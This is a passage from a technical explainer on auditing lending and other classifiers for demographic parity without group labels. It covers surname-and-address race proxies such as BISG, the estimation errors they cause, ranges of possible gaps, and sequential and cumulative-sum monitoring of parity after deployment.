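Human overrides are the most obvious threat. Suppose loan officers review the 250 refusals in cell 4 and approve 50 of them, all from group a. The true selection rates become 75% for group a and 65% for group b. The weighted estimate divides the new loans between the groups in proportion to their shares of the cell, which gives 69% and 71%. The estimated gap is therefore 2 points in favour of group b, when the real gap is 10 points in favour of group a.

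The classifier's own recommendations still satisfy parity, and the auditor can confirm that exactly if the lender records them separately from the final decisions. For the final decisions, the auditor can again only give a range for the gap. Fifty extra loans in cell 4 could put it anywhere from −10 to +10 points. An attribute model that uses the final decision as an input, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues propose, would handle the overrides correctly. But fitting it requires group labels for people whose applications went through the same officers, and the original training file contains no such people.

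The formula also fails if the auditor lacks some of the inputs. A lender may treat some inputs as trade secrets, or buy a credit score and delete it after the decision. People who look the same in the auditor's data then get different decisions for reasons that may be related to their group. The auditor has only a partial proxy for group, like an auditor who has only surnames or addresses.

A lender that wants to keep its inputs private could calculate h(x) and P(a|x) for each applicant and give the auditor only those two numbers, because the formula uses nothing else about the applicant. The auditor would then have to trust the lender's attribute model, or test it on applicants whose group the auditor can find out independently.

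The labelled file does not always need to contain the same mix of people as the live applicants. Kallus and colleagues' results on when the gap has a single value hold even if some values of Z are more common in one set than the other, as long as the group make-up at each Z is the same. Diana and colleagues require both sets to come from the same distribution. An attribute model that is correct for every x remains correct when the mix of applicants changes. The stricter condition is needed when the model's errors only cancel out on average, because a new mix can stop them from cancelling.

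Lenders usually have repayment records only for people they lent to. If an earlier rule chose those borrowers using the same inputs and nothing else, the selection did not change the group make-up at each x, but it may have if loan officers also used their judgement. If the earlier rule accepted only cells 1 and 2, the file contains nobody from cells 3 and 4, so the auditor has no basis for dividing the loans in cell 3 between the groups.

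Voluntary disclosure can cause a similar error. Suppose members of group b in cell 3 disclose their group half as often as everyone else. Group a then makes up one third of the cell in the labelled file, when its true share is one fifth. The weighted estimate becomes 67.2% for group a and 62.5% for group b, so a lender with exact parity appears to favour group a by almost 5 percentage points. Checking the attribute model on more volunteers would not expose the error, because group b would be underrepresented among them in the same way.

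## Why audits based on surname, address or other partial proxies go wrong

An outside auditor of a lender typically has each applicant's decision, name and address, and census tables showing which groups live where, but not the model's other inputs. A surname or an address is a partial proxy because it helps to predict a person's group, but people who share it may differ in income or payment history and so get different decisions. The weighted estimate is exact when the auditor has all the model's inputs, but can be wrong when the auditor has only a partial proxy. For example, it can show a gap in a model trained to parity when there is none.

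### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. As Kallus and colleagues recount, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that audits using BISG overstated disparities.

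BISG combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each small area. The calculation, as set out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), uses Bayes' rule. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ_k P(k | s) · P(g | k).

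Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname belong to group a and 60% to group b. As in the lending example, 70% of group a and 30% of group b live in the north of the city. For an applicant with this surname in the north, we multiply the surname and location shares for each group, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for group a and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for group b. The probability that the applicant belongs to group a is then 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 61%. For an applicant with the same surname in the south, the products are 0.12 and 0.42, so the probability of belonging to group a is 22%.

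Multiplying the two tables assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. In this example, it assumes that members of group a with this surname are as likely to live in the north as other members of group a. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names and extends the assumption to them.

Researchers also use BISG to study voting because California and most other states do not record race when people register, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) explains. Many voters have surnames missing from the census list, and standard BISG gives all of them the same starting probabilities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces these with predictions from a model trained on the names on the list. This can make the probabilities more accurate, but an audit's accuracy also depends on how the proxy relates to the decisions.

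### What the two estimates miss

Chen and colleagues showed that the error in the weighted estimate depends on how group membership and the decision D are related among people with the same information Z. For example, if Z is an area and members of a group get loans more often than their neighbours, the estimate for that group is too low, even if the auditor knows each area's make-up exactly.

The true parity gap can be split into two parts:

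gap = Cov(E[D | Z], π(Z)) / Var(A) + E[Cov(D, 1{A = a} | Z)] / Var(A),

where π(Z) is the probability of belonging to group a given Z, and Var(A) is the product of the two groups' shares of applicants. The part before the plus sign comes from differences between areas, and the part after it from differences between neighbours. The weighted estimate measures only the differences between areas.

The thresholded estimate is harder to predict because it also depends on whom the threshold misclassifies. If an auditor assigns everyone in a mostly white area to the white group, that group's estimated approval rate includes the area's Black residents. The estimated Black approval rate then leaves out Black applicants who live outside mostly Black areas. If they are richer than those in mostly Black areas, the estimate is too low. Differences between neighbours can add to this error or offset it.

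Chen and colleagues give an example in which a lender favours the disadvantaged group, b, within each neighbourhood. In the high-income neighbourhood, where 70% of residents belong to group a, the lender approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b. In the low-income one, where 30% belong to group a, it approves 20% of group a and 30% of group b. The true overall gap is 10 points in favour of group a, but the thresholded estimate is 46 points and the weighted estimate is 18.

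The researchers also tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. The public file contains no surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the weighted estimate left out this difference within tracts.

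The overstatement was larger at higher thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were more likely to live among other groups, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap. Weighting understated it only slightly.

### A false gap under exact parity

For a model with exact parity, the two parts of the gap add up to zero, so any difference between areas must be offset by an opposite difference between neighbours. An auditor who uses the weighted estimate sees only the difference between areas and reports a gap of

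Cov(h, π(Z)) / Var(A).

This is a false gap whenever selection rises or falls with the proxy.

Suppose an auditor of the parity-trained lender knows only whether each applicant lives in the north or the south. Group a makes up 70% of applicants in the north and 30% in the south. The lender accepts 80% of the northern applicants, made up of everyone in cell 1 and half of cell 2, and 50% of the southern ones. The weighted estimates are therefore

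group a: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%

group b: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%.

The true acceptance rate is 65% for both groups. Within each area, the lender accepts group b more often than group a, at 83% against 79% in the north and 57% against 33% in the south. Group b's overall rate is no higher because a larger share of its members live in the south, where the lender accepts a smaller share of applicants.

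This happens because the parity training made the lender accept more applicants whose inputs are typical of group b. Such applicants are more common in group b even among neighbours, so the change favours group b within each area. Address-based audits of ordinary mortgage lenders understated the gap because those lenders favoured white applicants over their neighbours. For this lender, the same method errs in the opposite direction.

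The next table gives the weighted estimate for four of the lender's possible rules, with gaps in percentage points.

| Cells accepted | True gap | Weighted by area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1, half of 2, 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 1, 3 | −10 | 4 |

The weighted estimate is exact for the most accurate rule, because that rule accepts everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Parity training removes the whole 40-point gap, but this auditor would conclude that it removed only 28 points. Thresholding by area sorts applicants into the same groups as the earlier threshold of one half, so it again shows a 30-point gap under exact parity. For the parity-trained lender, group b's estimated selection rate is 83% of group a's with weighting, which meets the four-fifths benchmark, but 63% with thresholding, which does not.

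These figures assume the area probabilities are right for the lender's applicants. Census tables describe residents, who may differ from the people who apply. If group a made up 20% of residents in the south but still 30% of applicants there, the false gap would grow from 12 to 15 points.

### Why proxy accuracy is a poor guide

A proxy distorts an audit less if it predicts the group but does not predict the decision within each group. Suppose that 85% of each group have a surname typical of that group and that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to area and to the other answers on the form. The auditor could then estimate group membership from the area, the surname, or both, as in BISG.

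| Information used | Guesses that are correct | Weighted estimate, true gap 40 | Weighted estimate, true gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 70% | 40 | 12 |
| Surname | 85% | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 85% | 40 | 7 |

An auditor who uses only surnames never reports a false gap but misses about half of any real one. Adding the address recovers the full 40-point gap under the most accurate rule but creates a false gap of 7 points under parity. The address is related to the lender's decisions even among members of the same group, so an auditor who uses it can mistake a difference between areas for one between groups.

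Figures like the 85% in this example are typical of BISG. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method for predicting race from names and addresses, reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, which assigns each borrower to their most probable group, cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95. This is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen non-member. It measures how well BISG ranks people by group, but not whether BISG's errors are related to the decisions being audited.

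*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) studied small-business loans and found large BISG errors for Black Americans. These errors were related to people's social and economic circumstances. They understated racial disparities in approval rates by 43%, and the understatement was greater for traditional lenders than for fintech firms. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the underlying gaps as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race probabilities based on images. Both figures rely on proxies, so the true gap could differ from both.

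Surnames are also related to people's circumstances. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared surname-based predictions of race with self-reported race in six US states. The predictions were less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women, particularly those who shared a surname with a partner of another race. These women also differed politically from other women of their race. As a result, methods that relied on the predictions nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party preference among Asian voters.

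In North Carolina, using maiden names made the predictions up to four times as accurate for women married to someone of another race. Dasanaike studied politics, but a lender's decisions could also be related to marriage, for instance through household income. The bias was largest for small groups.

Assigning everyone to their most probable group is common outside research too. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* examines a widely used commercial file that gives both predicted probabilities and a single label for each of about 262 million US voters. An auditor who buys such a file should use the probabilities, because the labels discard information that the weighted estimate is calculated from.

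Some auditors put proxy labels into a regression to control for other differences between applicants. According to Burning Cost (2026), a site about insurance pricing, the main finding of *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* is that errors in the proxy shrink the apparent disparity for some groups and inflate it for others. Greater overall accuracy does not necessarily solve this problem. *STRATA* argues that reducing the errors that place members of minority groups in the majority matters more.

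### Training and auditing with the same proxy

A developer without group labels might use area probabilities to train for parity. The reduction would then equalise the estimated selection rates, which in the lending example means accepting the same share of applicants in the north as in the south.

The most accurate rule that does this accepts cell 1 with probability 5/6 and cell 3 always. It selects 50% of applicants in each area, so an auditor who uses area as the proxy finds a gap of exactly zero, whether they weight or threshold. But the true selection rates are

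group a: 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.1 = 43%

group b: 0.2 × 5/6 + 0.4 = 57%.

The true gap is −13 points. The error is 38.5%, compared with 33.5% for a classifier trained to exact parity with real group labels. The audit shows full parity, but the lender has lost more accuracy without reaching it.

More accurate area probabilities would not help, because they are already correct for each area. The training has removed the only kind of difference this auditor can measure. An auditor with a different proxy would do better. With the surnames from the earlier example, the weighted estimate would be about −7 points, which is half the true gap but has the right sign.

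After a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta introduced a system to reduce bias in the delivery of adverts for housing, jobs and credit. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that the system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an advert's audience and adjusts delivery accordingly. It is unclear whether the system allows for errors in BISG. An outside audit that also relied on BISG could miss any bias those errors caused.

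Imana and colleagues studied outside audits in which the auditor pays for two adverts with the same target audience and compares who sees them. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor cannot weight individual people. If the auditor uses inferred race to choose the audience, each supposed racial group contains members of the other, which makes real differences in delivery look smaller. In simulations, uncorrected audits missed real bias when the sample or the bias was small. Correcting for known error rates made the audits more sensitive.

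### The range of possible gaps

Instead of choosing one estimate, an auditor can report the identified set of Kallus and colleagues. With s_z for the share of applicants with Z = z who get loans, and p_z for the share who belong to group a, its limits are

lowest gap = Σ_z P(z) · max(0, s_z + p_z − 1) / P(a) − Σ_z P(z) · min(s_z, 1 − p_z) / P(b)

highest gap = Σ_z P(z) · min(s_z, p_z) / P(a) − Σ_z P(z) · max(0, s_z − p_z) / P(b).

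To find the highest gap, the auditor assumes that as many loans as possible went to group a in each area. Suppose the parity-trained lender has 500 applicants in the north and 500 in the south. The north has 400 loans and 350 members of group a, and the south has 250 loans and 150 members of group a. Every member of group a could have a loan, leaving 150 loans for the 500 members of group b. The selection rates would be 100% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of +0.7.

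To find the lowest gap, the auditor assumes that group b received as many loans as possible. All 150 members of group b in the north could have loans, along with 250 of its members in the south. That leaves 250 loans for group a, so the rates would be 50% for group a and 80% for group b, a gap of −0.3.

An auditor who knows only the area therefore cannot rule out any gap from −0.3 to +0.7. Adding the surnames from the earlier example narrows the range to −0.22 to +0.30, but the direction of the gap is still unknown.

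### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for mortgage approvals among white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They took the decisions from a random sample of 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012, and the link between race and the proxies (county, income, or both) from the full set of records. The records included self-reported race, which let the researchers compare the ranges with the true gaps.

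The ranges comparing each group with everyone else always contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none excluded zero at the 5% significance level. Sample size accounted for very little of the uncertainty. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely helped. BISG itself could not be tested because the file contained no surnames.

They then assumed that the relationship between race and approval is similar for people with similar incomes. With income as the only proxy, this was enough to show that lenders approved white applicants more often than Black applicants or at about the same rate. It was not enough to show the size of the gap, or whether lenders approved white applicants more or less often than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. An auditor who has only the two separate files cannot check the assumption.

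Their other study produced much narrower ranges. It used records of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and whose ideal dose varies greatly between people. Their model recommended a high dose to patients whose predicted need was above 35 mg a week. They compared its true positive rates (the share of patients needing a high dose whom it correctly identified), not its selection rates.

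With two genetic factors as proxies, the audit showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model identified Asian patients less often than others. Adding current medications also showed, with 95% confidence, that the model did better for Black patients than for everyone else. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear. These proxies worked better than county and income because the genetic factors strongly predict both race and the right dose, and the model used them as inputs. A surname or an address seldom predicts a loan decision as well.

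*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a bank's data on customers' savings and occupation, combined with census tables of occupation and ethnicity. In 25,000 simulated audits, the range of possible gaps always contained the true value. The average of the possible gaps, used as a single estimate, had a mean error of only −0.002 across all the simulations, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.15.

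These simulated models were drawn at random, so there was no reason for the errors to favour one direction. That reasoning doesn't apply to a parity-trained model, which is not a random draw. For the lender above, the middle of the range is +0.2, although the true gap is zero.

### Can weak proxies be enough?

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case for partial proxies in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. They agree that using a proxy's guesses directly can mislead, but show that an auditor with three suitable proxies can correct the result without group labels. They prefer weak proxies because these reveal less about individuals, and suggest adding random errors to any proxy that is too accurate.

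The method needs at least three proxies and relies on how often they agree. With two groups, three proxies' guesses can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Among accepted applicants there are also seven unknowns: group a's share and two error rates for each proxy. If the proxies' errors are independent within each group and every proxy does better than chance, the auditor can solve for all seven. Repeating the calculation for refused applicants gives the selection rates.

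Zhu and colleagues tested this on seven models that predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data. The proxies were three programs that guessed race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. For demographic parity, the disparity estimated from the uncorrected guesses was off by 41% to 51% of its true value, and the weighted estimate was off by 58% to 67%. The correction reduced the error to between 15% and 45%.

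A simpler version, which assumes the same error rates for everyone regardless of the model's decision, was more accurate still, with errors of 11% to 31%. The researchers suggest that the full version was less accurate because the conditions it needs did not hold within the smaller subsets. All three programs used names, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

The full version usually did well on photographs of faces, where the researchers created proxies with independent errors. It reduced the error from 78% to 20% when the proxies were only 58% accurate. The simpler version could be worse than no correction. It raised the error from 7% to 21% when the proxies were 82% accurate.

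The simpler version would fail for the parity-trained lender. Guessing group a for everyone in the north is right for 70% of each group, so the correction would scale the 30-point thresholded gap up to 75 points, which implies an impossible selection rate of 102.5% for group a. It fails because area affects the lender's decisions, so the guesses have very different error rates among accepted and refused applicants.

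For the same reason, auditors of parity-trained models should be wary of the paper's guideline to trust an uncorrected proxy if it is accurate and the true disparity is small. Zhu and colleagues show that, with two groups, the error of the thresholded estimate is at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of two error rates, provided that the guesses are independent of the decisions within each group. Under parity this limit is zero. The surname guesses above meet the condition and give an estimate of zero, but the area guesses violate it and give a thresholded estimate of 30 points.

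An auditor can also learn the error rates from people whose group is known. Fabris and colleagues use quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a group is without trying to classify each person correctly. They run the lender's model on a small labelled set and split the set into accepted and refused people. They train a separate estimator on each part and apply it to the live applicants who received the same decision. Combining the estimated group shares with the known acceptance rate gives each group's selection rate.

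One of the simplest estimators corrects a count of guesses:

true share = (guessed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the lender, 61.5% of accepted applicants live in the north. The labelled set would show that 84.6% of accepted applicants in group a live there, compared with 38.5% in group b. The corrected share of group a among accepted applicants is (0.615 − 0.385) / (0.846 − 0.385), or 50%. The same calculation gives 50% among refused applicants, so both groups have a selection rate of 65%. With this correction, the area proxy correctly gives a gap of zero instead of the false gaps of 12 and 30 points.

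Fabris and colleagues show that the weighted and thresholded estimates are special cases of this approach, and that other quantification methods outperform them in tests of five common problems. Two of these methods measured disparities precisely but were poor at guessing any individual's group. Several remain unbiased when the groups' shares differ between the labelled set and the live applicants, as long as the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

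Their approach is designed for audits inside a firm. It needs group labels for people on whom the auditor can run the model, and the researchers assume the auditor has all the model's inputs. An outside auditor with only decisions, names and addresses has neither. Error rates from census or voter records are no substitute, because those records do not show whom the lender would have accepted.

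## How parity is lost after deployment, and which losses an auditor cannot see

Training for parity equalises selection rates in the population that the training data came from, and the theorems behind the reduction cover only that population. A lender's applicants change with the economy, the lender's advertising and its competitors, so a parity gap can open even if the model does not change. An auditor who starts with every input and a correct attribute model can detect some of these gaps without group labels, but others cannot be detected from the auditor's data.

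### Two changes in who applies

For a fixed group-blind model, the parity gap depends on how common each combination of inputs is among applicants, P(X), and on the group make-up of applicants with the same inputs, P(A|X). A covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(A|X), whereas a group-composition shift changes P(A|X).

Suppose the lender uses the mixture that reached exact parity, which accepts everyone in cells 1 and 3 and half of cell 2. Then a covariate shift reduces cell 3 from 25% to 10% of applicants and increases cell 4 from 25% to 40%. Out of 1,000 applicants, 530 now belong to group a and get 295 loans, while 470 belong to group b and get 205. The selection rates are 55.7% and 43.6%, a gap of 12 points. Group b loses more because 200 of its 325 loans used to go to applicants in cell 3.

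The weighted estimate still gives this gap exactly, even with the old attribute model, because the share of group a in each cell is still correct. The lender can also retrain without new labels by reweighting the old training file to match the new mix of applicants and running the reduction again. But it will have to give up more than before to reach parity. Refusing everyone in cell 2 would still leave a gap of 3 points, so the lender would also have to accept some of cell 4 or refuse some of cell 1.

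Suppose instead that every cell keeps its original size, but the share of group a in cell 3 rises from 20% to 50%. This could happen if a rival lender attracted many of group b's applicants from the south of the city and group a applicants with similar finances replaced them. Group a now has 575 applicants and 400 loans, and group b has 425 applicants and 250 loans. The selection rates are 69.6% and 58.8%, a gap of 10.7 points. The auditor's attribute model still assigns 20% of cell 3 to group a, so the weighted estimate remains 65% for both groups.

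### Why a group-composition shift can leave no trace

The auditor's live data consist of inputs and decisions. For a group-blind model, the probability of seeing inputs x with decision d is

P(x, d) = P(x) · P(d | x).

Neither factor involves group membership. The change in cell 3 alters only P(A|X), so the live data, and every statistic calculated from them, have the same distribution before and after it. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect this shift 5% of the time, however many applicants it covered.

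Waiting for repayment records would not help the lender's auditor, because both groups repay at the same rate within each cell. If they repaid at different rates, the change in cell 3 would alter the cell's overall repayment rate. But a change in the economy could do the same, and the auditor could not tell the two causes apart without group labels.

The auditor can still calculate how large a gap a shift of a given size could cause. If the share of group a in each cell might have moved by up to 5 percentage points since training, the lender's true gap could be as large as 7.7 points in either direction. But the 5-point limit is an assumption that the auditor cannot test with the live data.

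### Changes that combine the two

Real events rarely change P(X) or P(A|X) alone. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when one group's rate of good outcomes changes, for instance because a recession hits its members harder. They assume that people with the same group and the same outcome have the same mix of inputs as before. A group's selection rate is then

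π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where π is the share of the group who repay, TPR is the selection rate among those who repay, and FPR is the selection rate among those who default. The last two stay fixed, so the selection rate moves in a straight line with π.

For the lender's mixture, TPR − FPR is about 0.35 in both groups. If group b's repayment rate falls from 41% to 31%, its selection rate falls by 3.5 points, creating a parity gap of that size. If both groups' repayment rates fall by 10 points, parity still nearly holds. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful fixed classifier can satisfy parity before and after such a change only if the two groups' repayment rates change in one particular ratio.

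The weighted estimate of the gap is 0.1 points, while the actual gap is 3.5 points. The auditor sees slightly fewer applicants in the accepted cells, but the estimate barely changes because the old attribute model splits that drop between the two groups. No cell's share of applicants has changed by more than 2 points.

Equalised odds would be unaffected by this recession, since it compares the TPR and FPR, which have not changed. Asiaee and Aryan count that in its favour, but the advantage depends on their assumption. In the covariate shift above, the TPR falls from 80% to 78% in group a and from 85% to 77% in group b.

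An audit can also raise a false alarm. If group a comes to have twice as many applicants as group b, and each group is spread across the cells as before, both groups' selection rates stay at 65%. But the old attribute model is now wrong in every cell and produces a false gap of 2 points.

The table adds another covariate shift, in which extra applicants in cell 1 replace those who leave cell 3. Gaps are in percentage points.

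| Change | True gap | Weighted estimate | Overall acceptance rate | Change in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 65% | No |
| Cell 3 shrinks, cell 4 grows | 12.0 | 12.0 | 50% | Yes |
| Cell 3 shrinks, cell 1 grows | 10.0 | 10.0 | 65% | Yes |
| Cell 3 becomes half group a | 10.7 | 0 | 65% | No |
| Group b's repayment rate falls by 10 points | 3.5 | 0.1 | 63% | Slight |
| Group a sends twice as many applicants as group b | 0 | 2.0 | 65% | Yes |

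Some researchers try to protect a model against shifts in advance instead of detecting them later. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests several such methods on group-blind models under simulated changes in the population. One of them, Shifty, returns no classifier when it cannot find an acceptable one, which happened in up to half of the runs at some settings.

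### Warning signs that need no group labels

Firms often monitor a model's inputs and raise an alarm when the inputs stop resembling the training data. For the lender, this would catch both covariate shifts, but it would also raise an alarm when more people from group a applied, which doesn't harm parity. The alarm also doesn't measure the size or direction of a gap. An auditor who has the same inputs and an attribute model can estimate both with the weighted estimate.

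The overall acceptance rate is a weaker signal. It falls from 65% to 50% when applicants move from cell 3 to cell 4. When they move from cell 3 to cell 1, it stays at 65% because the lender accepts both cells, even though the gap is then 10 points.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares a model's feature attributions on new data with those on the training data. These attributions score how much each input contributed to a prediction. He finds that they reveal changes in the model's behaviour more sensitively than other measures of shift, which helps to separate changes that affect the model from those that do not. But a fixed model's attributions depend only on the inputs, so they cannot reveal the change in cell 3 either.

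The last two signals both have versions that compare groups directly. *FairCanary* (2021) compares the predictions for one protected group with those for another, whereas the earlier monitoring systems it describes compared live predictions with training predictions. Mougan Navarro also tests whether attributions differ between groups. These versions address fairness itself, but they need group labels.

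### Drift in real populations

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Race was not an input. They then applied the models to about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023 and compared accuracy by race and sex for each quarter.

The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three original models. The gap between Black and white patients grew in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients. The patient population also changed, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6% to 11.5%.

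The study did not report selection rates, but its results imply that some of them drifted apart. At the start, only 3.7% of the patients whom the mortality model flagged as high-risk died, so nearly all the flags were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 12.5 points lower for women than for men, which means the model flagged women about 12 points less often. The gap in false-alarm rates then grew, and the gap in selection rates must have grown by almost as much.

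Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population became less reliable. They recalibrated twice for mortality, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size for readmission, limited its growth for mortality, and made no difference for pneumonia. So an update that improves a model overall can leave a fairness gap unchanged.

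These were retrospective tests of models that nobody had trained for parity, and no doctor acted on the predictions. Evidence from lending is thinner. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that a credit model's parity gap by race varied between about 1 and 3 points across test years, with the largest changes in 2020 and 2021. The researchers simulated the recession in those years, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much a real lender's gap would move.

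### Repeated tests and false alarms

Even an auditor who has group labels for live applicants can get false alarms by testing repeatedly. If the lender maintains exact parity all year and the auditor tests for a gap on new data every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Adding each month's data to the old and retesting at the same 5% level doesn't solve this, because an auditor who continues for long enough is certain to get a false alarm.

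Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets against parity. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In each round they take one new applicant from each group and update the stake:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ (D_a − D_b)].

D_a and D_b are the two decisions, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The auditor sets λ, the size and direction of the bet, from earlier results before seeing the new decisions. Under parity, D_a − D_b averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every pair of applicants and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the audit. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid.

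If there is a gap of size Δ, the expected number of rounds before the alarm grows roughly in proportion to

(1/Δ²) · log(1/(0.05 Δ²)).

A gap of 3 points therefore takes about 22 times as long to detect as a gap of 12. If the auditor allows a tolerance, Δ becomes the amount by which the gap exceeds it. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting the 12-point gap would take more than three times as long as with no tolerance. The test still works if parity holds at first and fails later, provided the gap persists.

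Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data, checking for equal selection rates among people with a positive outcome. Uncorrected permutation tests sometimes detected differences faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Halving the permitted error rate at each new test controlled false alarms when nothing changed, but made detection slower than with the betting test.

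Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, report a running estimate of the gap with a margin of error. Their pointwise margin is correct with 95% probability at any one time chosen in advance. Their uniform margin is correct at all times at once with 95% probability, so it has to be wider. For t pairs of applicants, the pointwise margin is

√(2 · log(2/0.05) / t).

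By the paper's formulas, the pointwise margin would exclude zero for the lender's 12-point gap after about 500 pairs, and the uniform margin after about 2,500. An auditor who intends to stop as soon as the margin excludes zero needs the uniform one. The paper's experiments use only pointwise margins.

The required sample can also become impractically large. In one simulated bank, the monitor received each applicant's group and decision but not the credit score or other details that influenced what happened next. Henzinger and colleagues allowed for links between successive applicants by setting a very cautious upper limit on how long those links could last. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but its margin of error still covered every possible gap. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about a trillion observations.

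### Cumulative-sum monitors

A running average is slow to show a new gap between groups. If 10,000 pairs of decisions at parity are followed by 2,000 pairs with a 12-point gap, the average gap is only 2 points. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) treat fairness as something that changes while a system runs, and conclude that no single monitoring method suits every kind of change.

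A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, is designed for small changes that persist. The auditor measures the gap in each batch of applicants and keeps a score:

new score = max(0, old score + gap − allowance).

The score rises when a batch's gap is above the allowance and falls back towards zero when the gap is below it. Narla sets the allowance at 0.11, which is a conventional limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01, and raises the alarm when the score passes 0.1. The lender's 12-point gap would add about 0.01 per batch, so the alarm would come after ten batches. The 10.7-point gap from the group-composition shift is below the allowance, so it would never trigger the alarm if the auditor measured it without noise. A lender who has promised exact parity would need a much smaller allowance.

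Narla contrasts the CUSUM with Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool that calculates bias measures for each scheduled batch and raises an alarm when a batch's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. Because Clarify tests each batch separately, it can miss a small excess that recurs. Narla tested the CUSUM only on simulated shifts, each of which reversed 60% of the improvement from post-processing.

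A CUSUM makes false alarms rare on average, but it does not limit the chance of ever raising one, and making them rarer delays the detection of real changes. With 1,000 applicants per batch and a true gap of exactly 10 points, sampling noise would set off Narla's alarm about once every 70 batches, by a standard approximation. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to differences in error rates between groups of patients, reports both the average time between false alarms and the detection delay. The paper describes the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

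All of these monitors compare decisions between groups, so they need group labels for live cases, and KAISEN also needs the outcomes. A lender without such labels could run a CUSUM on the weighted estimate instead. That would detect a covariate shift, but the change in cell 3 would not affect the score.

### When the lender updates the model

A lender may also replace the model while the applicants stay the same. If the attribute model is correct for every set of inputs, the auditor can recalculate the weighted estimate with the new acceptance probabilities, without new labels.

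An attribute model whose errors cancelled out under the old rule can be badly wrong when the rule changes. The earlier model that merged cells 1 and 3 estimated the gap exactly for the parity mixture. If the lender goes back to accepting only cells 1 and 2, the same model estimates a gap of 14.5 points, when the true gap is 40.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask how many labelled people an auditor needs if the owner may replace the model after the audit. They describe an earlier proposal by Yan and Zhang that allows an update only if the decisions on the audited people stay the same. The audited sample contains enough information to reconstruct the model, so this condition rules out almost every real update.

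Instead, Ajarra and Basu give the auditor a list of models that the owner might adopt. In a weak audit, the auditor looks for one model on the list with the same parity gap as the current one. In a strong audit, the auditor looks for all of them, so that the owner can choose among them. For a weak audit of a finite list, a sufficient number of samples is of the order of

(18/ε²) · log(8M/δ),

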